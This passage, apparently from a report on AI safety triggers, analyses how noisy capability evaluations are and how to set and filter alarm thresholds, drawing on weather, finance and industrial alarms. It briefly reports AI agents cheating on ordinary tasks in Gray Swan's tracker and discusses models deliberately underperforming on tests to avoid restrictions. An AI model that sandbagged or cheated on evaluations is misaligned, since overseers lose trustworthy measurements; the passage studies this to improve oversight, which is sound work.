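Claude Opus 4.6 had an even wider interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, so few tasks were too hard for it. Tasks that a model almost always solves can show that its limit is higher, but not how much higher, so the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

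The same effect appears in a simpler test that measures a capability with 100 equally hard questions. Assume each step up in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. As the model's score approaches 100%, the error in the score shrinks, but the error in the estimated capability grows.

| True success rate | Standard error of the score | Error in capability, compared with a 50% score |
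|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.0 times |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 1.7 times |
| 95% | 2.2 points | 2.3 times |
| 99% | 1.0 point | 5.0 times |

Near the top of the scale, a large gain in capability raises the score by only a point or two, so random variation can easily obscure the gain. The score's error bar also narrows there, so an auditor who looks only at it would conclude that the test had become more precise.

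The proposal on LessWrong to halt development when a model's time horizon passes two months would be difficult to apply, because two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours and METR's longest task at the time of its review was under 30. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even at 16 hours, the usual error of a factor of two in either direction would give a range from 8 to 32 hours, which is two doublings. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, so at that pace the range covers slightly more than a year of progress. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

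Some of the uncertainty comes from the analysis rather than the test runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent horizons by as much as a quarter. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the Opus 4.6 estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Excluding METR's public tasks reduced that estimate from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because of a handful of research tasks on which the model had done very well.

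The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every model's horizon raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

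A trigger based on the long-run pace can therefore be more reliable than one based on a single model's level. ErnestScribbler notes a possible exception. METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and distort the slope.

A recent change of pace is much harder to detect than the long-run trend, because only a few models provide evidence of it. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures of AI progress but not in a fourth, a coding benchmark for which it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived. With so little data, Epoch AI had limited power to detect a change.

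Nguyen and Fithian raise a different objection to judging the pace of progress by time horizons, which is that horizons can double at a steady rate while capability rises unevenly. They re-estimated how hard each task is for AI and found little increase in difficulty between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

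### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Gray Swan's tracker

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item at the same time. A model that does well on benchmarks on which other models do poorly gets a high score, even if it was never tested on the easy ones. The drawback, Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that a score has no meaning outside the index, whereas a time horizon is a number of hours.

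Pooling benchmarks reduces the noise from any one of them, but benchmarks that no longer challenge the model contribute little. If an index pools nine equally informative benchmarks and the latest model has nearly maxed out six, the error in its index score will be about 1.7 times as large as it would be if all nine were still useful. An auditor should therefore count only the benchmarks that still separate the newest models. For a trigger based on pace, the relevant error is the error in the difference between two models' scores.

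The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, reported as the average rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The repeats do little to reduce the standard error if an agent either always or never cheats in a given scenario. The standard error would then be about 10 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 5 points for Gemini 4 Neon, however many times Gray Swan repeated the test. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. But an agent that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios would score 8.0%, and one that cheated one time in five in a single scenario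 would score 0.8%, so another set of scenarios could make the gap between the models with those scores much smaller or larger. A company that set a trigger at 5% would need more scenarios to tell reliably whether a model had crossed it.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averaging more readings reduces noise, which pushes scores up as often as down, but it doesn't reduce bias, which pushes every score in the same direction. Suppose the test in the running example scores 5 points too low on average. When true capability reaches the danger level of 60, a single score has a 5% chance of reaching 60 by luck, while the average of nine independent scores for the same model has practically none. Averaging therefore makes the trigger less likely to fire, even though it makes the estimate more precise. With capability rising by 2 points a month, even a noiseless version of this test would reach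 the threshold two and a half months late.

Weak elicitation is a common cause of low scores. The developer may use poor prompts, unsuitable tools or too small a budget for the model's work. METR tries to deal with this by tuning its setup on a separate, smaller set of tasks before the main test, and by checking afterwards that the model had a large enough budget.

Contamination can instead raise a score, because a model that saw the questions in training can do well without having the skill. After Opus 4.6 did very well on the public research tasks, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them, and Anthropic said it had not. METR thought the results were legitimate because the model was also strong on similar tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent contamination.

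Faulty tasks can cap the score. If 2% of tasks are impossible because they contain mistakes, even a perfect model will score 98%. A developer measuring the length of task a model can complete with 99% reliability would then get zero for every model. METR (2026) estimates that measuring this properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them.

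A model might also underperform on purpose, for instance if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. More runs would not reveal this, since the model could underperform in every run. When evaluating GPT-5 before its release, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it also found many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Both checks depend on access that an outside auditor may not have.

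Finally, a test can measure something other than what the trigger is about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert index scores into time horizons, which adds uncertainty, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But errors of a factor of two don't explain a gap that large. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a developer whose trigger concerns real research needs some measurements of real research.

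## Weighing false alarms against late ones, and back-testing the rule

A developer that knows how far its scores move by chance still has to choose the reading at which it will act. A lower threshold means more false alarms and fewer late ones. The developer can use statistics to describe this tradeoff, but to choose a threshold it must also judge how bad each kind of error would be.

### The cost-ratio rule

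Suppose a developer believes there is a probability *p* that its model has reached the danger level. If it adopts the stricter safeguards and the model turns out to be safe, it pays C_F, the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing and the model is dangerous, it pays C_M, the cost of a miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

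*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/21, or about 5%, so the developer should act even when it is 95% confident the model is safe.

Weather forecasters use an equivalent rule, which is to take a precaution when the probability of the event exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The two rules agree because C_M is the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus their cost, which is subtracted because a dangerous model needs them anyway.

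For AI triggers, a miss usually means the trigger fires at a later test. If both kinds of error last until the next test, the length of the interval cancels out, and the developer only needs to compare a month of unneeded safeguards with a month of missing ones. The ratio also depends on the response. Extra monitoring has a low enough C_F to be justified at a probability of 1% or less, while a halt to development has a much higher C_F and needs stronger evidence.

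If the developer in the running example, where the danger level is 60, knows nothing about its model except this month's score, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability of danger exceeds | Act at a score of |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 60 |
| 5 times | 17% | 57 |
| 20 times | 5% | 55 |
| 100 times | 1% | 53 |

Nobody can say precisely how much harm a misused bioweapons model would do, but the table suggests that a precise estimate isn't essential. Estimates of 20 and 100 lead to results only 2 points apart, which is one month of progress.

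In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) found something similar for volcanoes. They calculated what it would have cost to close or evacuate the area whenever a machine-learning forecast based on seismic data passed a threshold. Changing the assumed costs greatly altered the savings but barely moved the best threshold. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, acting on the forecasts would have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms for a single eruption. That figure assumes that everyone obeys and that evacuation removes all the danger to life.

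Ardid and colleagues' results for Whakaari, a New Zealand volcano whose 2019 eruption killed 22 people, also show how easy it is to misapply the rule. They assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five costs $20 million, which averages $4 million per miss. The cost-ratio rule would then recommend acting at a probability of 11%. Yet the best threshold for the forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89. The two numbers are compatible because the forecast is a score that rises with the likelihood of an eruption, rather than a probability. A developer with a test score of 0.80 likewise has to work out what probability of danger the score implies before using the rule.

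### Why most alarms can be false

That probability depends on the base rate, the share of assessments in which the danger is real. At a base rate of 5%, 1,000 assessments would involve 50 dangerous models and 950 safe ones. A test that detects 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones would raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of its 140 alarms would be true.

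The test leads to the right decisions, though a board that looked at this record might conclude that it was bad. With misses 20 times as bad as false alarms, acting on every alarm is right, because a 32% chance of danger is far above the 5% threshold for acting. Doing nothing when there is no alarm is also right, since only 5 of the other 860 models (0.6%) are dangerous.

A second, independent alarm would raise the probability of danger from 32% to 81%, but at this cost ratio the developer already had enough reason to act after the first. A persistence rule is worth its delay only when one alarm leaves the probability below the threshold. If only one model in 200 were dangerous, for instance, a single alarm would imply a probability of 4.3%, and asking for a second test would make sense.

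### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

This calculation counts the harm from each false alarm separately. If false alarms also make people ignore later warnings, each one does more harm than the calculation includes, and the threshold should be higher.

American tornado warnings are a good test of this effect, since about three in four are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, with other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher proportion of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that proportion was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. However, as Black and Ashley (2011) note in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*, Simmons and Sutter used casualties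 as a stand-in for people's response and had no direct evidence that the warnings had lost credibility.

Surveys that ask people what they did have produced different results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,100 adults in the southeastern United States and matched their answers to county records. About 87% of the warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, but respondents estimated 39% on average, and their estimates did not correlate with the actual rates. The actual rate did not predict whether they had taken shelter or other protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier national survey of 804 people found less protective action in counties with more false alarms. In Japan, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective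 actions* used a survey of 419 residents after a tropical storm in 2023 and found no significant effect, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small one.

Experiments are more useful than surveys for establishing cause, because people who live with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that surveys don't capture. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 people in the United Kingdom for an online game. In each of ten seasons, players saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection against extreme weather. One group received false alarms in 48% of the first nine seasons, while a group with accurate forecasts received them in 13%. When both groups received a warning in the tenth season, the first offered 305 points on average and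 the second 330. The effect is real but small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. A third group, whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons, offered 349 points after a warning and also offered more when there was no warning.

The way a warning is worded may matter more than the number of false alarms. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated frost cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt when the chance of frost was at least 20%. Participants made worse decisions when the aid gave very many or very few false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of frost along with the advice improved their decisions and made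 them more willing to follow the advice.

Evidence suggests that professionals mostly keep responding when alarms are frequent or often false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) recorded 396,011 alarms from patient monitors in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed half of the most serious alarms within 11 seconds, and that time rose by one second for every extra 128 alarms an hour. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, however, student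 pilots who were also trying to keep a simulated aircraft on course complied less with traffic alerts as false ones became more common.

None of these studies involved a company's board or a regulator. Like air traffic controllers, boards can examine the evidence behind an alarm and have a duty to respond. But a controller soon sees whether two aircraft were converging, while a board that approves safeguards for a model may never find out whether the model needed them, so it can't learn how reliable the alarms are. Unlike a resident in a tornado's path, a board can also rewrite the warning system. After a few expensive alarms, it is probably more likely to raise the threshold than to ignore it. A regulator doesn't pay for the safeguards itself, but it has to justify them to the companies that pay for them.

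The cost-ratio rule can include a loss of trust. Suppose one real danger lies ahead, and each false alarm makes the board 5 percentage points less likely to act on it. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, this adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the harm of a false alarm, which doubles it. The developer should then act at a probability of 9% instead of 5%, or at a score of 56 instead of 55. The British experiment would suggest about half that effect per false alarm, so the threshold should move only slightly. Reporting a probability is a better remedy, because a board told that there is a one-in-three chance that a model is dangerous has no reason to feel misled if the model turns out to be safe.

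### How economists judge early warnings

Economists have tried for decades to predict financial crises, which are rare and expensive, and they have developed ways of grading the indicators. In the signals approach of Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart, each indicator gives a signal when it passes a threshold. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, extended the approach into a working system at the Federal Reserve. A signal counts as good if a crisis follows within a set period, such as 24 months, and as false otherwise. The noise-to-signal ratio is then

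(share of calm months with a signal) / (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)

A ratio of 1 means the indicator is useless, because signals are as common in calm times as before a crisis. The test that detected 90% of dangerous models and flagged 10% of safe ones has a ratio of 0.11.

Early users of the approach chose the threshold with the lowest ratio, which can be a mistake because the ratio measures how believable an alarm is and doesn't account for how bad a miss is. Suppose a stricter threshold detects only 20% of dangerous models but flags just 1% of safe ones. Its ratio is 0.05, less than half the original threshold's. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, then over the 1,000 assessments above, the original threshold's errors are as bad as 195 false alarms and the stricter one's are as bad as 810.

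*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* reports that Edison's work confirmed the approach could identify countries vulnerable to a crisis, but that the approach gave many false alarms and couldn't predict when a crisis would begin. Poor timing is a serious weakness because policies take time to work. Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, therefore judged indicators by what policymakers need. A signal should come at least a year and a half before a crisis, so that banks have time to respond, but no more than five years before, because acting too early does harm too. It should also be stable, since officials hesitate to act on a warning that comes and goes. Because nobody could agree on how much harm errors do, Drehmann and Juselius compared indicators across all possible thresholds instead of choosing one.

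The credit-to-GDP gap and the debt service ratio did best. The credit-to-GDP gap measures how far lending to households and businesses, relative to GDP, has risen above its long-run trend, and it works best several years before a crisis. The debt service ratio is the share of income spent on interest and repayments, and it works best closer to the crisis. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann later found in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* that household debt and cross-border debt were about as informative in more recent data.

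An auditor can apply the timing test to an AI trigger by comparing how far ahead it warns with how long the developer needs to respond. If protecting a model's weights from theft takes nine months, an indicator that detects every dangerous model two months ahead fails the test, however few false alarms it gives.

### The bank capital buffer

The credit-to-GDP gap also guides the size of the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of shareholders' money that national authorities can make banks hold under the Basel III rules to absorb losses. The suggested buffer rises steadily from zero when the gap is 2 percentage points to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10. An error of one point in the gap changes the suggested buffer by only about 0.3 points, so noise can't switch the whole buffer on or off. Most AI commitments instead attach a large package of safeguards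 to a single threshold, where a small error can determine whether the whole package applies.

Authorities usually give banks up to a year to comply with an increase in the buffer, but a cut takes effect at once. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, the Bank of England immediately cut the buffer from 1% to zero and cancelled a planned increase to 2%. Gradual increases make sense because banks need time to raise capital and credit booms take years to develop. In a crisis, though, banks that must preserve their capital may stop lending when the economy most needs credit, so it makes sense to release the buffer immediately.

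Those speeds would be wrong for AI. The buffer is a reserve for banks to use when trouble arrives, so regulators relax the requirement at that point. Filters against misuse and protections against theft are needed while the danger is present, so a developer needs to introduce them quickly and be slow to remove them. Developers can still use the regulators' method of choosing the speed in each direction by considering the consequences of delay.

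### The Sahm rule

The Sahm rule is a clear example of a smoothed trigger. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 to start automatic payments to American households early in a recession. The rule fires when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months. The averaging prevents one odd month from starting the payments, and the fixed threshold leaves officials little room to argue about whether a recession has begun.

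The rule fired in August 2024, when the government published July's figures. Unemployment had averaged 4.13% over three months (4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%), which was 0.53 percentage points above the earlier low of 3.60%. But the economy kept growing for the rest of the year. Sahm cautioned at the time that the signal might be false, because much of the increase came from new people looking for work, including immigrants, and less than usual came from layoffs. The indicator measured unemployment accurately, but its link to recessions had weakened. An AI test can lose its link to danger in the same way, for example when developers begin to train models on tasks similar to those in the test.

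The government later revised July's unemployment rate to 4.2%. That revision alone would have lowered the reading to 0.50, exactly on the threshold, although revisions to the months that set the earlier low also affect the reading. A back-test on revised data therefore uses numbers that nobody had when the decision was due. Similarly, a trigger based on METR's time horizons should be tested on the estimates as METR first published them, including those it later corrected.

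### A warning sign from ecology

Some systems fluctuate differently as they approach a tipping point, and the change can serve as a warning. For example, a lake or fishery may recover more slowly from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. If a share *a* of each disturbance remains at the next reading, the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²). When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, and successive readings become more alike.

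Much of the evidence for early warning signals came from systems that researchers already knew had collapsed. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed the problem with this in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated populations that could collapse by chance alone, without approaching a tipping point, and then picked out those that collapsed. The collapsed populations showed the supposed warning signs more often than the simulations as a whole, because a run of bad luck looks like a slow recovery.

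The method is a poor fit for AI capability, which climbs instead of returning to a resting level after a disturbance. Smoothing can also create the sign the method is meant to detect. If monthly errors are independent, consecutive three-month moving averages still share two of their three errors, so successive readings look alike even when nothing has slowed down.

### What back-testing can and cannot do for an AI trigger

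To back-test a rule, an auditor runs it on old data, using only what was available on each date, and counts the false, late and missed alarms. AI triggers have very few real crossings to test against. The Sahm rule could be tested against eight US recessions between 1970 and 2020. Even a rule that detects eight out of eight could have a true detection rate as low as 69%, by the calculation used for the 12 successful cyberattacks in the previous section. For a rule that detects three out of three, the figure is 37%. Both figures are generous, because the calculation assumes that nobody chose the threshold by looking at the cases it had to detect.

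An auditor may not know which past alarms were true. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. The absence of a biological attack since then doesn't show whether it did, because the safeguards may have prevented one or nobody may have tried. Counting only losses that have occurred would always favour doing nothing. Ardid and colleagues saw this at Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano. Toward the end of a long period without a damaging eruption, acting on forecasts had cost more in total than never acting would have, although the volcano was still dangerous.

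Back-testing can still measure some things well. A developer can run the rule on old models that almost everyone now considers harmless to see how often it gives false alarms, and on a series of checkpoints to see how often it switches on and off. It can also measure detection delay by using made-up danger levels. In the running example, it could set these at scores of 30, 35 and 40, use many extra questions to establish when the model really passed each one, and measure how late the rule fired. This doesn't test whether a score of 60 is the right place to expect danger.

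Where past events are few, Ardid and colleagues recommend simulating possible futures, but the running example is simple enough to calculate directly. The table below gives the average result of firing at the first score that reaches each threshold. The total counts each month without needed safeguards as equal to 20 months of unneeded ones. The last column repeats the calculation for a test that scores 5 points too low, for example because of weak prompts.

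| Alert threshold | Months of unneeded safeguards | Months without needed safeguards | Total cost | Total cost if the test scores 5 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 8.9 | 49 |
| 58 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 57 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 55 | 2.6 | Under 0.01 | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| 53 | 3.6 | Under 0.01 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

If the test is accurate on average, 57 gives the lowest total of these thresholds. It is slightly above the 55 that the cost-ratio rule gives for a single score, because a trigger that doesn't fire one month can still fire the next. But setting the threshold 4 points below 57 adds only 1.4 to the total, while setting it 3 points above adds 6.7. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that the test scores 5 points too low, 55 gives a lower total than 57.

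Ardid and colleagues make a similar recommendation for volcanoes, where the best threshold is apparent only in hindsight. They advise authorities to start with a threshold that works tolerably well under many assumptions and adjust it as results come in. A developer can choose such a threshold now, but adjusting it is harder because the developer must find out which alarms were true. A simulation can't show this, because its results depend on the noise, rate of progress and possible bias that the developer puts into it.

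## Choosing a filter and calculating its delay

If single scores are too noisy to act on, a developer can combine several of them using a method called a filter. A filter might average the scores, wait for several high ones in a row, or add up the evidence month by month. All of these methods rely on older scores, which come from less capable checkpoints when capability is rising. A filter that reduces noise therefore usually also delays the trigger.

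### Moving and exponential averages

A moving average is the mean of the last *n* scores. If their errors are independent, averaging divides the noise by √*n*. When capability rises steadily, the average matches the true level at the midpoint of its window, so it lags by (*n* − 1)/2 readings.

In the running example, a four-month average cuts the noise from 3 points to 3/√4 = 1.5 points. It also lags true capability by 1.5 months, during which capability rises 3 points. When the average reaches the danger level of 60, true capability is typically already 63.

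An exponential average gives a fixed weight *w* to the newest score and the rest to the previous average:

new average = *w* × latest score + (1 − *w*) × previous average

With a weight of 0.4, a previous average of 55 and a new score of 60 give an average of 57. Each score counts 0.6 times as much as the one after it and never drops out. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook on quality control, gives the formula for the noise, which settles at √(*w*/(2 − *w*)) times the noise in a single score. The lag on a steady climb is (1 − *w*)/*w* readings. A weight of 0.4 therefore also halves the noise and lags by 1.5 months.

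| Months in the moving average | Exponential weight with the same effect | Noise in points | Lag in months | Lag in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 15 |

Long averages add more lag here than they remove in noise. Extending the average from one month to four removes 1.5 points of noise and adds 3 points of lag, while extending it from four months to 16 removes only another 0.75 points of noise and adds another 12 points of lag.

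After a sudden jump, the exponential average reflects 40% of the change at the first test, and the four-month moving average reflects 25%. By the fourth test, the moving average reflects the full change, while the exponential average reflects 87% of it.

A developer can remove the lag by fitting a straight line to the last four scores and using the line's value for the latest month. But the slope is also uncertain, which raises the noise to 2.5 points, not much less than the noise in a single score.

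### Waiting for several high scores in a row

If a persistence rule requires *k* high scores in a row, and each score has a probability *p* of reaching the threshold, the average number of tests before the rule fires is

(1 − *p*^*k*) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*^*k*)

Suppose true capability stays at 57 and the threshold is 60. Each score then has a 16% chance of reaching 60. A developer that acts on single scores has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. If it waits for three scores in a row to reach 60, the chance falls to about 3%.

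The three-in-a-row rule takes longer than the single-score rule to fire when the danger is real. At a true level of 63, it takes 4.3 tests on average, compared with 1.2 for a single score. At exactly 60, where each score is as likely to fall short of the threshold as to reach it, it takes 14 tests, compared with 2. Capability rises past 60 in the running example, so the wait is shorter. On average, the single-score rule fires in month 0, when capability reaches the danger level, and the three-in-a-row rule fires in month 3, when capability is 66.

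Chemical plants and refineries widely use persistence rules, which they call delay timers. In *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan, Izadi and Chen calculated the tradeoff between errors and delay for a sensor whose readings average 0 in normal operation and 2 during a fault, with somewhat more noise during the fault. With no timer, the alarm was on for 25% of normal time and off for 25% of faulty time, and it started 0.2 readings late on average. Requiring three readings in a row cut both error rates to 6.4% and raised the delay to 2.9 readings. Requiring five cut the error rates to 1.0% and raised the delay to 7.7 readings. Each extra reading added more delay than the one before.

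Adnan and colleagues required as many consecutive low readings to clear the alarm as high readings to raise it, so missed alarms fell along with false ones. A developer that delays only raising the alarm gets fewer false alarms but not fewer missed ones. With monthly tests, a delay of 7.7 readings would be nearly eight months.

The automation company Emerson advises plants to delay the start of an alarm only if operators can safely ignore a brief crossing, such as the surge in flow each time a pump starts. If operators have to respond to every crossing, it recommends delaying the end of the alarm instead. Dangerous capability is more like the second case because it doesn't subside as a pump surge does. The only reason to delay the start is that the score might be wrong, and a developer can often address that by adding questions to this month's test, which costs money but avoids waiting for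 next month's.

### Adding up the evidence with a cumulative sum

A persistence rule ignores how high or low each score is. A 59 restarts the count just as a 40 would, and a 60 adds no less to it than an 80. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, does take the size of each score into account. It works like this:

1. Choose a safe level and a higher level that the rule should detect quickly, such as 57 and 60.
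2. Subtract the midpoint of the two, 58.5, from each new score.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
4. Fire when the total passes a set limit.

At a true capability of 57, the total tends to fall by 1.5 points a month, and at 60 it tends to rise by the same amount. Resetting it to zero prevents a long run of low scores from cancelling new evidence of danger. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a course on quality control, tabulates the limits needed for various false alarm rates. For one false alarm every 300 tests, the limit in this example is 3.892 standard deviations, or 11.7 points.

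Here is the calculation for seven invented scores:

| Month | Score | Score minus 58.5 | CUSUM total | Scores of 60 or more in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 57 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | +3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 63 | +4.5 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 6 | 59 | +0.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 64 | +5.5 | 14.0 (fires) | 1 |

The score of 59 in month 6 restarts the persistence rule, although it is hardly evidence that the model is safe. The CUSUM fires a month later. It also gives a rough date for the change, which Bourazas places just after the total was last at zero. Here that is month 4. Applying OpenAI's "several months" clause requires such a date.

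The same method works for counts of incidents, but with a different number to subtract. For detecting a rise from two incidents a month to four, Bourazas's formula gives (4 − 2)/(ln 4 − ln 2), or about 2.9, as the number to subtract from each month's count.

### How much faster is it?

Quality engineers compare rules by their average run length, the average number of readings before a rule fires. Their usual baseline is the three-sigma chart, which fires when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this chart gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average and takes 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A standard CUSUM gives a false alarm only every 465 readings and detects the same shift in about 10. But for a shift of three standard deviations, the three-sigma chart takes 2.0 readings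 and the CUSUM takes 2.6. An exponential average with a weight of 0.4 is a good compromise, detecting the small shift in 13 readings and the large one in 2.0.

In the running example, it is fairest to compare the rules at the same false-alarm rate. A single-score rule needs a threshold of about 65.1 to match the false-alarm rate of the other two. The table gives the average number of tests before each rule fires if true capability stays at the level shown.

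| True capability | One score of 60 | One score of 65.1 | Three scores of 60 in a row | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 (false alarm) | 6.3 | 300 | 296 | 300 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 23 | 14 | 8.2 |
| 63 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 69 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The CUSUM has a shorter delay than the persistence rule at every dangerous level. The persistence rule needs at least three tests to fire, however high the scores are.

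When capability climbs by 2 points a month, though, most of this advantage disappears. On average the CUSUM fires in month 2.4, the single-score rule with the higher threshold in month 2.5, and the persistence rule in month 3.0. Capability moves quickly through the range where accumulating evidence helps, so a high threshold does almost as well, and it is much easier to write into a policy and audit. A CUSUM is more useful for an indicator that moves slowly compared with its noise, such as a rate of misbehaviour that rises over many months.

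A developer with reason to be suspicious can also start a CUSUM partway to its limit. Engineers do this after repairing a machine, in case the repair has failed. Starting the textbook's CUSUM at half its limit shortens the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, but reduces the interval between false alarms only from 465 readings to 430. A developer could do the same after retraining a model to stop it from cheating.

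### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay in detecting a change approaches the shortest achievable as false alarms become rarer. He compared it with all rules whose false alarms are at least a chosen average time apart. In the worst case, the change arrives at the least convenient moment, after the most misleading possible run of earlier readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a tribute to Lorden's work, describes his proof as the first optimality result for the problem.

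In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are fairly common. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes the quantity the CUSUM minimises as the longest average delay that any sequence of readings before the change could produce. The CUSUM's average delay is longest when its total is zero at the time of the change.

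The proofs assume that the readings are independent and switch suddenly from one known distribution to another. In the running example, the readings are independent but capability rises gradually, so a high single-score threshold can do nearly as well without contradicting the theorem. The theorem doesn't determine how many false alarms a developer should accept or which level of capability is dangerous.

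Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection* that Lorden's measure is somewhat pessimistic, and describe Albert Shiryaev's alternative for people who have some idea of when the change will come. His method combines a forecast of the date with the readings, and raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened is high enough. In a simulated shift of one standard deviation, cutting the chance of a false alarm about tenfold, from 5.9% to 0.56%, lengthened the average delay by five readings, from 8.9 to 13.9. That extra delay may be negligible in a factory, but for a developer that tests monthly it is five months, or 10 points of capability in the running example.

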